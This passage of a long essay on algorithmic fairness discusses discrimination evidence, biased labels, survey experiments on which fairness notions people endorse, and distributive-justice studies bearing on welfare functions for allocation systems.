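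*Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) compares discrimination in hiring and housing by combining 2,928 results from correspondence experiments around the world, published between 2000 and 2024. In the housing experiments, researchers write to landlords instead of employers and count favourable replies, such as an invitation to a viewing. Racial and ethnic discrimination was about 15% stronger in hiring. If minority applicants received 80 favourable replies from landlords for every 100 that majority applicants received, they would receive about 69 from employers. Discrimination by social origin, meaning class and wealth, was about 43% stronger in housing. When Devos and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the 15% difference fell to 7% and the 43% difference rose to 73%.

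They found no significant difference between the two markets for gender, disability or sexual orientation, but these estimates are so imprecise that large differences could exist.

Devos and colleagues suggest that landlords use social background to guess who will fall behind with the rent, whereas employers can rely on formal qualifications. A letting agency that compares only racial groups could therefore satisfy its fairness condition and still turn away poorer applicants who would have paid reliably. It would do better to define its groups by social background as well. Evidence about a domain can thus help decide first which groups to compare and then which rates to equalise.

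Results also depend on when and where researchers run the experiment. *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) reanalysed experiments with more than 1.4 million applications and found that discrimination tends to rise when unemployment is high, with consistent evidence for racial and ethnic minorities in Western Europe. In an earlier meta-analysis, Lippens and co-authors found that ethnic discrimination in hiring had recently declined in Europe, while Quillian and colleagues found no such decline in the United States. A company that chose its fairness notion based on a French experiment from a recession year would have to ask how much of the result applies to its own applicants.

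### Whether equal selection rates lower performance

Demographic parity avoids the problem of unreliable labels, but it might make a firm hire weaker candidates. Economists have mostly studied this question through affirmative action policies, which favour disadvantaged groups in hiring or admission.

Neumark and Holzer (2000), in *Assessing Affirmative Action*, concluded from a long review of American research that employers could adopt affirmative action with relatively little loss of efficiency. As they acknowledge, the main weakness of this conclusion is that economists had produced extensive evidence of discrimination but much less on performance. Holzer (2007), in *The economic impact of affirmative action in the US*, found that beneficiaries often have weaker credentials, but that there is little solid evidence that they perform worse at work. He also found that the policies shift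 only a modest number of jobs and university places, so they are a weak test of equal selection rates.

A tougher test comes from India, where the law reserves 22.5% of central government jobs for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that have long faced exclusion. The quota matches their share of the population in the 1950s, so the policy is closer to demographic parity than American preferences are, although it is based on the population rather than the applicants. *Does Affirmative Action Reduce Productivity?* (Deshpande and Weisskopf, 2014) studies the policy's effects on the Indian Railways, which has roughly 1.5 million employees. The railways often failed to fill the quotas for senior posts, so these groups' actual share varied between regions and years, which allowed a comparison.

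Deshpande and Weisskopf used data for eight railway zones from 1980 to 2002. They measured output by the distance that passengers and freight travelled, and estimated how much of it each zone's resources could explain:

ln(output) = b₀ + b₁ ln(capital) + b₂ ln(labour) + b₃ ln(fuel) + b₄ time + u

The term u covers whatever the resources and the general trend don't explain. A zone is more productive if it carries more than expected given its trains, staff and fuel. Deshpande and Weisskopf examined whether productivity was lower where the Scheduled Castes and Tribes held more posts, especially in the top two grades, where almost all employees from these groups had been hired or promoted through the quotas. They found no sign that it was, and in some versions of the analysis, a higher share in senior posts was associated with higher productivity.

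This result is a correlation, so other factors could hide a loss due to the quotas. For example, better schools in one region could produce both a more efficient railway and more qualified candidates from the Scheduled Castes. Deshpande and Weisskopf examined how the railways fill posts and considered several explanations of this kind, which left them more confident in their result. They also discussed whether their measure of output misses changes in the quality of service. The study covered only eight zones, so it could easily have failed to detect a small loss.

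Most of the senior employees who benefited from the quotas would not have scored high enough in the entrance exams to win an unreserved post. If the exams measured ability well, we would expect productivity to suffer, but the study detected no loss. Any loss may have been too small to detect, or a more diverse staff may have made up for it. The exams may also have understated what these candidates could do. In that case, the exam score was a biased label, and a system trained on it would have learned to reject capable people.

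### What biased labels do to equal opportunity

In the hiring example, equal opportunity appeared to hold because the system hired 80% of the applicants whom assessors had labelled qualified in both groups, including 24 of 30 in group B. Suppose the assessors underrated group B, and 12 of the rejected applicants they labelled unqualified were actually qualified. Group B then had 42 qualified applicants, of whom the system hired 24, so the true rate is 57%, although the firm would still calculate 80% from its records.

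Equal opportunity inherits the bias because its formula counts only people labelled as qualified, which leaves out the 12 people. Collecting more data doesn't help if the same assessors supply the labels. Under demographic parity, the gap is 50% against 30% in either case. Predictive parity is also unchanged here because the mistakes affect only rejected applicants, so 24 of the 30 people hired from B still count as qualified. It would be distorted if managers underrated group B's employees at work.

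A system that learns from rewards can have the same problem. If a biased manager gives a good employee from group B a poor rating, the system receives −1 instead of +1 and becomes less likely to hire similar people. The firm never sees outcomes for rejected applicants, but *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a supervised model trained on earlier labelled data could estimate them. This is practical if the earlier labels are sound, but a model trained on the labels in this example would probably classify the 12 rejected applicants as unqualified.

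Correspondence experiments can give a rough idea of how large the error might be. Suppose that assessors overlook qualified people in group B to the same degree that employers in an experiment overlook Black applicants, that they label group A correctly, and that the system rejects everyone they overlook. If white applicants receive 1.4 times as many callbacks as Black applicants, the 30 people labelled qualified in group B correspond to 30 × 1.4 = 42 who are actually qualified.

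| Source of the callback ratio | White callbacks per Black callback | Qualified people in B | Share of them hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 1.50 | 45 | 53% |
| Braun and colleagues, Black men in management | 1.40 | 42 | 57% |
| Quillian and colleagues | 1.36 | 41 | 59% |
| Kline and colleagues | 1.09 | 33 | 73% |

These are illustrations, since deciding to phone an applicant is not the same as judging whether he or she is qualified. The true rate is below 80% in every row, so at each of these ratios the system would violate equal opportunity while appearing to comply in its records. The violation ranges from 7 to 27 percentage points.

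The same numbers can be used to check Gajane and Pechenizkiy's step from documented discrimination to demographic parity. With 42 qualified people in group B, true equal opportunity would require the firm to hire about 34 of them, ten more than it does now. If it still hired 6 unqualified people from B, its selection rate for the group would be 40%. Demographic parity requires 50%, the rate for group A, so at least 8 of the 50 people hired from B would be unqualified. With Kline and colleagues' ratio, at least 17 would be unqualified.

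Biased labels alone would justify equal selection rates only if they explained the whole difference between the base rates of 50% and 30%. That would require a callback ratio of about 1.67, higher than any in the table. A firm may have other reasons to want demographic parity, such as making up for barriers that applicants faced earlier in life, but it would need separate evidence for those reasons, and the law would have to allow the policy. The firm would also have to choose carefully among the applicants in group B. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* describes how a firm that hires under-qualified women merely to equalise the rates may later use their poor results to justify hiring more men.

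### What a callback gap leaves open

Callbacks are an early and rather crude measure of hiring outcomes. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that they could not translate their results into gaps in hiring or pay, and that they tested only jobs advertised in newspapers, although many people find work through friends and relatives. Applicants with distinctive names may not represent the average Black applicant, and some employers may not notice the names. Because the applicants are fictitious, none of these experiments measures how well they would have done the job.

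Correspondence experiments also can't reveal the true base rates, because the researchers make the two groups equally qualified, whereas real applicants vary in schooling and experience. Discrimination may have affected that experience. Braun and colleagues cite a study by Bohren and colleagues (2025) in which an early callback gap kept inexperienced Black applicants from gaining experience and so contributed to later gaps. An assessor who then labels such an applicant unqualified for a senior post may be accurate, so correcting the labels would not remove this barrier.

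Even where the labels are clearly biased, several remedies are possible. The firm could switch to demographic parity, keep equal opportunity and estimate a correction, or replace impressions with tests, as the results of Braun and colleagues would suggest for some jobs. It could also have new assessors review a random sample of rejected applicants from both groups, with names and other signs of group membership hidden. If the assessors judged many more group B applicants in the sample to be qualified than the records show, the firm would have an estimate of the bias for its own applicants, which no study of other employers can provide.

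## Experiments on which algorithms people consider fair

A firm that knows how biased its labels are still has to decide which rates to equalise, and it can't learn that from studies of discrimination. Some researchers have therefore shown members of the public imaginary algorithms or decisions, asked which ones are fair, and worked out which fairness notion best matches the answers. Two early experiments gave fairly clear results, but later ones have complicated both.

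### Matching people to notions in twenty questions

For *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One hundred people considered algorithms that predict whether defendants will reoffend, and another hundred considered algorithms that predict skin cancer. Each question showed the race, gender and true outcome of ten imaginary people, along with two algorithms' predictions for them. Participants chose the algorithm they thought was more discriminatory and explained why in a text box.

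Srivastava and colleagues wanted to match each participant with one of four fairness notions. Two were demographic parity and predictive parity, which they called equal false discovery rates. The third, error parity or equal accuracy, compares the share of wrong predictions across groups. The fourth compares false negative rates, which in the crime scenario are the shares of reoffenders whom the algorithm rated safe. The researchers registered their expectations in advance. Because of the COMPAS dispute, they expected most people to want equal false positive or false negative rates in the crime scenario. They expected most to want equal accuracy in medicine, where research had relied heavily on white men.

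There were 9,262 possible questions, and with questions in random order it would have taken at least 600 to identify a person's notion. The researchers therefore used a program that picked each question in the light of the earlier answers and stopped after 20 at most. It begins by giving each notion a probability of 25%. For each notion, it then calculates how unequally an algorithm treats the groups:

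E = 1/(2N) × Σ [(b_G/μ)² − 1]

Here b_G is the rate that the notion compares, measured in group G, and μ is the average of that rate over the N groups. If the groups have equal rates, E is 0. The program assumes that people usually, but not always, pick the algorithm that is more unequal by their own notion. The probability that someone picks algorithm 1 is:

e^E₁ / (e^E₁ + e^E₂)

Suppose there are four groups, and algorithm 1 predicts that all the Black women will reoffend and nobody else will, while algorithm 2 flags the same share of every group. Under demographic parity, E is 1.5 for algorithm 1 and 0 for algorithm 2, so a supporter of demographic parity would pick algorithm 1 with a probability of 82%. If the two algorithms are equally unequal under the other three notions, supporters of those notions would pick it with a probability of 50%. Picking algorithm 1 once raises the probability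 that a participant supports demographic parity from 25% to 35%, and picking it in six such comparisons in a row raises it to 86%. The researchers matched a participant to a notion once its probability passed 80%.

Demographic parity matched the answers of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. The notions predicted in the study's registration matched far fewer, with equal false negative rates matching 4% in the crime scenario and equal accuracy matching 3% in the cancer scenario. Most of the remaining participants' answers matched none of the notions tested. Careless clicking is unlikely to explain the result for demographic parity, because simulated random answers seldom matched it.

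Some participants may have matched demographic parity only because the task was difficult. Demographic parity is the only one of the four notions that ignores the true outcomes, so someone who found those outcomes hard to follow and looked only at whom each algorithm had flagged would have given the same answers as a convinced supporter. Srivastava and colleagues checked this on a small scale with a menu that displayed the group differences under each notion. In the crime scenario, 17 of 20 participants still matched demographic parity, but in the cancer scenario only nine of 20 did. The paper describes this as a majority in both scenarios, which is wrong for the cancer scenario. Twenty people are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that some of the support in the cancer scenario came from the difficulty of the task.

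The results also depended on which fairness notions were tested. The main test did not include equal false positive rates, although the researchers had named them in their first hypothesis. In a rerun with 50 participants, they added this notion and left out demographic parity, the main competing notion. Their original expectations then fit the responses much better. About half the participants matched none of the notions, but in the crime scenario 32% matched equal false positive rates and 18% matched equal false negative rates. In the cancer scenario, the most common match was equal accuracy, at 28%.

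The participants were also unusual in that 74% were liberal, compared with 33% of Americans, and two thirds were between 25 and 40. None had a personal stake in the outcome. The two algorithms in each question were equally accurate overall, so participants could prefer equal rates without giving up accuracy.

### Merit, race and priority

*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports a lending experiment involving two notions from bandit research, meritocratic and calibrated fairness. In the experiment, a loan officer has $50,000, and two applicants each want all of it. Participants learned the applicants' repayment rates and rated three decisions from 1 ("not fair at all") to 9 ("completely fair"): giving everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, splitting the money equally, and splitting it in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates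 of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200. The design resembles older surveys on how to divide goods, but Saxena and colleagues chose the decisions to distinguish between individual, meritocratic and calibrated fairness.

In the first study, 200 American Mechanical Turk workers each saw one of four pairs of repayment rates. They rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal one for every pair. They also preferred it to giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, but the difference was not significant for 90% and 10% or 100% and 20%. Saxena and colleagues concluded that people tend to prefer calibrated fairness.

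The decision people prefer is weak evidence of which fairness notion they support. Meritocratic fairness allows all three decisions, since none gives the weaker applicant more, so its supporters could have preferred any of them. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the proportional split also differs from calibrated fairness as Liu and colleagues defined it. Under that definition, an applicant's share depends on how often he or she would repay when the other would not. With repayment rates of 70% and 40%, that happens 42% of the time for the stronger applicant (0.7 × 0.6) and 12% of the time for the weaker one (0.4 × 0.3).

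| Repayment rates | Stronger applicant's share, proportional split | Stronger applicant's share, original calibrated fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 70% and 40% | 64% | 78% |
| 90% and 10% | 90% | 99% |
| 100% and 20% | 83% | 100% |

In the last row, the original version would give the stronger applicant everything. A second study tested the same pairs with 1,800 participants, who this time rated the proportional split as fairer in all four cases than giving everything to one applicant. The two studies support dividing money in proportion to merit, a looser idea than calibrated fairness. They don't show what people would think of a bandit that can fund only one applicant. Such a system has to use the shares as probabilities, and someone who approves of splitting money 64–36 may still dislike a lottery with those odds.

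The second study also told participants that both applicants were men, one Black and one white. With the two widest gaps, people thought it fairer to give everything to the stronger applicant than to split the money equally, but only when the stronger applicant was Black. With rates of 70% and 40%, they thought the equal split was the fairer of the two, but only when the stronger applicant was white. Saxena and colleagues read this as some support for affirmative action. None of the three notions, as they had set them up, would let race affect the decision.

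Later evidence suggests that this support depends heavily on who is asked. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one on hiring and one on bail. Each participant read about one algorithm. The "fair" algorithm was equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group. The "affirmative" one gave priority to groups that had historically faced discrimination, and the "discriminatory" one gave priority to groups that past decisions had favoured. A control group learned nothing about whom the algorithm favoured.

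People rated the fair algorithm above the affirmative and discriminatory ones in both domains. In hiring, they rated the affirmative algorithm above the discriminatory one, but in bail they rated the two about equally badly. In hiring, liberals rated the affirmative algorithm as highly as the fair one, while conservatives considered it as unfair as the discriminatory one. In bail, politics made no significant difference, but race did, with participants from racial minorities rating the affirmative algorithm more favourably than white participants did.

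Lima and colleagues use "fair" to mean something close to individual fairness. When fewer people in one group are qualified, as in the hiring example, a firm can reach demographic parity only by giving that group some priority. This makes the broad support for demographic parity in 2019 seem less certain. Srivastava and colleagues found little difference between liberals and conservatives, but only 19% of their participants were conservative, and participants did not have to say whether one group should get priority.

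### Equality that costs something

Srivastava and colleagues asked separately about accuracy. One algorithm was 94% accurate overall, with 89% for women and 99% for men. A second was nearly equal, at 90% and 92%, and a third was exactly equal, at 86% for both. More people chose the most accurate algorithm when the stakes were high, as in predicting skin cancer, than when they were low, as in predicting the severity of flu. But the exactly equal algorithm was less accurate for both women and men than the most accurate one, so people could reject it and still care about equality.

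A much larger study, *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), later found a similar preference in four domains. Each of its 777 American participants considered either prison sentences, mortgages, health insurance or hiring. The options for trading off fairness and accuracy ranged from an algorithm that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that does not favour brunettes but is highly incorrect. The share who put accuracy first was 80% for prison, 78% for insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring. The differences between the domains were not statistically significant.

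Brunettes, however, have no history of exclusion from mortgages. Some participants said that favouring one group was better than marginalising another, though Bosri and colleagues point out that the two have much the same consequences. Participants might have tolerated far less bias if the algorithm had turned away Black applicants, so these percentages are a poor guide to what people would accept in a real lending system.

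People also seem to care about why groups differ. This matters because of infra-marginality, the problem that groups with different underlying distributions can have different error rates or accuracy even when a decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying. If most borrowers in group A have a 90% chance and most in group B have a 65% chance, the groups' repayment rates will differ widely despite the identical cut-off. The name comes from economics, where the marginal borrower only just passes the cut-off and infra-marginal borrowers pass easily. A group's average includes both.

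In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested how knowing about such differences affects people's judgments. Their 85 participants, mostly with some technical background, considered a cancer prediction system for patients of "Race A" and "Race B". They learned, for instance, that a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. They then rated three final systems, with accuracies of 88% for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

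Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the models differed in accuracy by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. They rated it significantly above the system that averaged the two figures and somewhat above the one that raised the weaker group to 88%. Their preference for keeping the gap over raising the weaker group's accuracy is odd, because raising it would have harmed nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the original figures as a reference point. Some participants may also have doubted that 88% was achievable for both races.

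The amount of training data also affected the ratings. If the race with the less accurate model had far less data, participants did not clearly prefer any of the three systems. If it had more data, they usually rated the system that kept the accuracy gap significantly higher, presumably because they could not blame the gap on poor data collection. This study is about equal accuracy, so it does not directly contradict the finding on demographic parity, but it shows that people may support equality until they learn of a difference that seems legitimate to them.

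### Different notions for different features

The studies described so far inferred people's views from their reactions to examples. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) instead explained fairness notions to people and let them choose. They recruited 30 people without AI expertise, gave them a model that rates applicants' credit as good or bad, and spent nearly two hours with each person. Participants chose the features on which the model should not discriminate, picked a notion for each feature and set the largest violation they would tolerate. They could choose from eight notions or invent their own.

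The analysis covers 26 people, and 20 of them used different notions for different features. One participant used a measure of individual fairness for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers and conditional statistical parity for gender. Conditional statistical parity means equal approval rates among applicants who are alike in legitimate respects:

P(D = 1 | L, G = A) = P(D = 1 | L, G = B)

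L stands for the legitimate features, such as savings and employment. A bank can meet this condition and still approve fewer women overall if fewer women have large savings.

Participants chose counterfactual fairness the most, in 31 of 128 pairings of feature and notion, often to make sure that an irrelevant feature had no influence. They used notions of their own 28 times, mostly combinations of existing ones. Nobody chose demographic parity. Participants also considered features other than race and gender, and 15 of them wanted to check whether the model discriminated based on whether an applicant had given a telephone number.

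A lender should not conclude that no customer wants equal approval rates, because the sample is small and the software's descriptions of each notion's strengths and limitations may have steered some choices. Luo and colleagues also excluded four people who thought the model should use whatever best shows ability to repay, because that view concerns the model's inputs rather than its results. But the low support for demographic parity matches an earlier study by the same group, *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), in which 18 people ranked the same eight notions for credit. None put demographic parity first, though two ranked it third.

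### Whether the domain or the question explains the differences

The 2022 proposal assumes that different domains call for different fairness notions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that public attitudes to AI in general vary by domain. The experiments on fairness also cover different domains, but they differ greatly in how they pose the question.

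| Study | Domain | What people judged | What they favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Crime, skin cancer | Predictions of two equally accurate algorithms | Demographic parity |
| Saxena and colleagues | Loans | Three ways to divide $50,000 | Shares in proportion to repayment rates |
| Lima and colleagues | Hiring, bail | A description of one algorithm | Equal treatment of similar people |
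| Tong and colleagues | Cancer | Accuracy figures for two races | Equal accuracy, unless the groups already differ |
| Bosri and colleagues | Prison, mortgages, insurance, hiring | Trade-offs between bias and accuracy | Accuracy |
| Luo and colleagues | Credit | Notions explained one by one | Mostly counterfactual fairness and custom notions |

When researchers asked the same question in different domains, the main answer barely changed. The most common choice was demographic parity for both crime and cancer, accuracy for both prison and mortgages, and equal treatment for both hiring and bail. Changing the question within a domain often changed the answer. Support for demographic parity in the cancer scenario fell from 73% to 45% when participants could see the alternatives worked out. In criminal justice, Lima and colleagues cite a study by Harrison and co-authors that found a preference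 for equal false positive rates in bail decisions. Equal false positive rates were also the most common match in the crime scenario after Srivastava and colleagues removed demographic parity. The question format therefore seems to explain more of the conflict than the domain does.

It can also explain why demographic parity did so well in the 2019 study. Participants saw the race, gender and outcome of ten imaginary people, but not their savings, qualifications or criminal records. One participant complained of not knowing their age and education. Nobody could ask for similar people to be treated equally, because the only similarity they could see was the outcome itself. In the studies of loans, hiring and credit, where participants had relevant information about applicants, they tended to want decisions to reflect it. A bank that cited the 2019 result to justify equal approval rates would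 be relying on answers from people who were shown no financial information.

The domain still matters for some questions. Lima and colleagues found more sympathy for priority in hiring than in bail, perhaps because people had different groups in mind. Participants mentioned women more often for hiring, and racial minorities and the poor more often for bail. Bosri and colleagues found a clear difference between domains when fairness competed with privacy. The privacy risk was that an employee could discover whether a person's sensitive data had helped train the system. 76% of participants put fairness first in hiring and 63% in prison sentencing, but only 46% did in insurance and 40% in mortgages. However, the type of sensitive information also changed with the domain, from criminal records in hiring to mental health in insurance, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

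### Objections to relying on public opinion

Even if a survey avoided these problems of format, critics could still object that people had not understood the notions they endorsed. In the credit study, nine of the 26 participants said that the notions took considerable time and effort to understand. Questions about predictions or sums of money are easier to answer, but Luo and colleagues warn in *EARN Fairness* that such methods hide the notions, so researchers may match people with one they would reject. Explanations help, but people can remain confused. One participant in the credit study objected to group notions because a bank would have to favour women with exactly the same income as men. That is a fair complaint about demographic parity, but conditional statistical parity, which his team was debating, can be defined to compare only people with similar finances.

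Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, tried to solve this by starting from people's own words. They asked 18 people what fairness in credit meant to them, explained existing notions as examples, and then helped each person turn their idea into something measurable. One participant wanted to measure how often the model gives a good rating to creditworthy foreign workers who have paid late in the past. Participants could also set rules about the process, such as that gender must not contribute to the rating. In most cases, the software calculated whether the model met the criterion, and a short quiz tested participants' understanding. This approach reduces the risk of attributing views to people that they don't hold. But each session took about an hour and a half, so the study would be hard to repeat with a representative sample.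 The 18 people also produced a wide variety of criteria, which would give the lender even more notions to choose from.

Majorities can also be mistaken or prejudiced. Saxena and colleagues note that people often make inconsistent moral judgments, and their own results could be an example, since participants judged the same division of money differently depending on which applicant was Black. Some readers may see this as a reasonable wish to correct past injustice and others as a double standard, and collecting more responses won't show who is right. A majority also depends on who is in the sample. Two thirds of the participants in the study by Lima and colleagues were white, so a simple vote on affirmative bail algorithms would have mostly recorded the views of white people. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting groups separately, but someone must then decide how much weight to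 give each group.

The EARN study used negotiation instead of a vote. After the individual sessions, Luo and colleagues formed three teams of people with different preferences and asked each team to agree unanimously. The first team voted to shorten the list and then argued about the remaining options. The second got stuck because nobody changed position after hearing the others. In the third, two members dominated the debate. All three teams compromised by combining conditional statistical parity with one or two individual fairness notions. In the first team's version, which is quite practical, the lender would first check approval rates across groups, then use counterfactual fairness to reconsider a case if somebody complained.

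Negotiation made people give reasons, which a poll doesn't. It may also have favoured those who held out longest, since combining everyone's favourite notions is the easiest way to reach unanimity. Nobody tested whether a model could satisfy the combined notions or how much accuracy it would lose. The participants were 17 people in Glasgow, none of them bankers or regulators, so they can hardly represent everyone with an interest in credit.

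The findings of the credit studies may not represent the views of the people whom credit decisions affect most. These studies recruited "decision subjects", meaning ordinary people who might one day apply for a loan. In the study with 30 recruits, 16 had never applied for one, and most were graduates in their twenties. Luo and colleagues did not tell participants how the model would rate them, because people tend to think a system fairer when it favours them. This is a sensible precaution against self-interest, but it also leaves out the experience of being refused a loan, which could change the results. In the prison scenario, Bosri and colleagues found that members of minority groups were less willing than others to accept automated decisions at all. Experiments that offer only a choice of algorithms can't record that view. Most of these experiments also ask about a single decision, although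 other researchers have studied how people's perceptions develop over repeated decisions.

The most serious objection to choosing a fairness notion from surveys is that people may be wrong about what is fair. Srivastava and colleagues distinguish descriptive ethics, which studies people's moral attitudes, from normative ethics, which asks what people should do. Their experiment is descriptive, and they class the work of Gajane and Pechenizkiy as normative. But they also argue that, because algorithms affect people's lives, the most appropriate notion of fairness is the one that reflects people's own idea of it. That is a normative claim, which an experiment cannot establish however many people take part. Saxena and colleagues claim less, treating public attitudes as one contribution to a discussion between technologists and ethicists.

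Opinions can still matter in that discussion. Tong and colleagues argue that a measure people consider unfair may undermine trust in the system, so a hospital has a practical reason to know what its patients think. People's reasons are also useful because others can examine them. The credit applicants who objected to the use of telephone numbers argued that giving one was unrelated to the ability to repay, which a bank could check.

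Some disagreements about fairness are also partly about facts. Lima and colleagues found that liberals were more likely than conservatives to regard several groups, including racial minorities and women, as marginalised, and they suggest that this helps explain the dispute over affirmative algorithms. If someone opposes priority for Black applicants because they believe employers already treat everyone alike, correspondence experiments can test that belief. But evidence may not change many minds. Lima and colleagues found that telling some participants that companies had refused to hire people from marginalised groups had no significant effect on how they rated the algorithms.

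## Surveys on how to divide goods, and the welfare functions they support

Many reinforcement learning systems divide goods such as green time at a junction, bandwidth or vaccines, rather than accepting or rejecting people. The designer has to choose a welfare function to combine the recipients' benefits. Psychologists and economists were studying how people divide goods long before such systems existed, and have repeatedly found that the division people prefer depends on the good and on why the recipients have a claim to it.

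### Principles that change with the setting

In 1975 the social psychologist Morton Deutsch distinguished three principles of division: equity (shares in proportion to contributions), equality and need. He predicted that groups would favour equity when their main goal is productivity, equality when it is good relations among members, and need when it is members' welfare and development. The same people might therefore divide a sales bonus by results, a restaurant bill equally and a medical budget by how ill each patient is.

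Institutions vary in a similar way. In *Local Justice* (1992), the social theorist Jon Elster examined how they allocate scarce goods and unavoidable burdens. American transplant centres gave kidney patients points for a good tissue match and for time on the waiting list, colleges relied heavily on academic records, and many firms laid off their newest workers first. Elster studied rules in use, which may reflect the bargaining power of doctors or unions as well as ideas of justice.

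People also judge prices and wages against earlier ones. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) interviewed residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone for *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*. Of 107 respondents, 82% thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. In another scenario, unemployment had risen and similar shops were paying $7 an hour. Most respondents (83%) thought it unfair to cut a current employee's wage from $9 to $7, but only 27% objected to paying a replacement $7. The wage is $7 in both cases, so a welfare function that depends only on final amounts would not capture the difference.

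### The same fruit, divided by need or by taste

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards. In the basic version, Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of vitamin F from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 from each fruit of either kind. Both men care only about the vitamin. Of 163 respondents, 82% gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each received 800 milligrams. Only 2% gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, although this division produces the most vitamin F in total.

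In the taste version, the same numbers describe what the men would pay. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, and Smith would pay up to 50 cents for either. Support for equal benefit collapsed:

| Basis of the claim | Smith's figure | Respondents | Chose equal benefit | Chose largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 50 mg | 163 | 82% | 2% |
| Need | 20 mg | 146 | 82% | 3% |
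| Need | 9.1 mg | 52 | 38% | 12% |
| Taste | 50 cents | 122 | 28% | 35% |
| Taste | 20 cents | 102 | 6% | 47% |
| Belief | 50 mg | 145 | 51% | 7% |

Respondents were willing to compensate Smith for a poor metabolism, but much less willing to compensate him for a weak liking for fruit. Even for metabolism, their willingness had a limit. When Smith got only 9.1 milligrams of the vitamin from each fruit, equal benefit would have left Jones with only two grapefruit, and most respondents gave Jones more. In the belief version, where the men only disagree about how much vitamin the fruits contain, a third of respondents ignored the disagreement and split both fruits evenly.

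In another version of the question, grapefruit contains only vitamin F and avocado only vitamin G. Jones needs F, plus some G to absorb it, while Smith needs only G. The two men can reach the same combinations of benefits as in the basic version. Yet among 110 respondents, 37% chose equal benefit, compared with 82% in the basic version, and 38% chose the largest total, compared with 2%. The split with the largest total may have looked like an even division, because in this version it gives each man half the avocados and gives Jones all the grapefruit, which Smith can't use. Whatever the reason, a welfare function calculated from benefits alone can't reproduce this change in responses, because it must choose the same pair of benefits in both versions.

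Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, aged 18 to 23, who answered the question at the end of their entrance exam. Some may have treated it as a puzzle, although economists gave almost identical answers to the basic version. The imaginary setting is probably a smaller problem than the narrow sample. *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) found that high real stakes make no significant difference to measured fairness preferences.

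### Luck, merit and cost in 60 countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden, 2026) reports an experiment with a much broader sample of more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant acted as a spectator who decided how much two real online workers would earn. One worker had received a $6 bonus and the other nothing. The spectator could leave these amounts unchanged, change them to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3.

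The researchers randomly assigned each spectator to one of three versions. In the first, a lottery decided who got the bonus, and in the second, the more productive worker won it. In the third, a lottery decided, but half of any money taken from the winner disappeared, so the choices were $6 and $0, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 each. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, an account of the working paper, reports the average inequality that spectators chose, on a scale from 0 (equal pay) to 1 (everything to one worker), as 0.366 for luck, 0.678 for merit and 0.417 for luck with a cost. Compared with luck alone, merit raised acceptance of inequality by 85%, and the cost raised it by only 14%. An earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found the same contrast in the United States and Norway, with Americans accepting significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical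 situations.

Countries disagree mostly about whether luck justifies inequality. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, which announced the paper's publication in September 2026, the view that only merit justifies inequality is most common in democracies that are richer, more equal and more individualistic. In China and India, most people opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. A company that trained one system on European judgments and used it worldwide would therefore impose a view that many of its users reject. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) report in *Attitudes to inequality* that richer people within countries are more meritocratic, so a survey of affluent customers would probably overstate support for merit.

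"Merit" can mean several things. *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice* (Schokkaert and Overlaet, 1989) used a Belgian questionnaire about dividing what people had produced together. Respondents saw effort as the main justification for unequal incomes but disagreed strongly about rewarding innate ability. The size of the difference in performance may matter less. *Fairness in Winner-Takes-All Competitions* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with more than 7,000 Americans, who widely accepted extreme inequality of earnings even when the winner had only just beaten the runner-up. Many Americans therefore seem to accept the kind of result that Liu and colleagues objected to in meritocratic fairness, at least when people compete for money.

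### Five welfare functions

Suppose a vaccination programme has three possible plans for two districts. The first plan would prevent 200 illnesses in one district and 1,200 in the other, the second 400 and 900, and the third 500 in each. The totals differ because some plans send more doses to places that are hard to reach. Let u₁, …, u_N be the benefits to N people or groups.

The utilitarian sum adds the benefits, u₁ + … + u_N, so it doesn't matter who receives them. Nash welfare multiplies them, u₁ × … × u_N, so a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Maximin maximizes only the smallest benefit.

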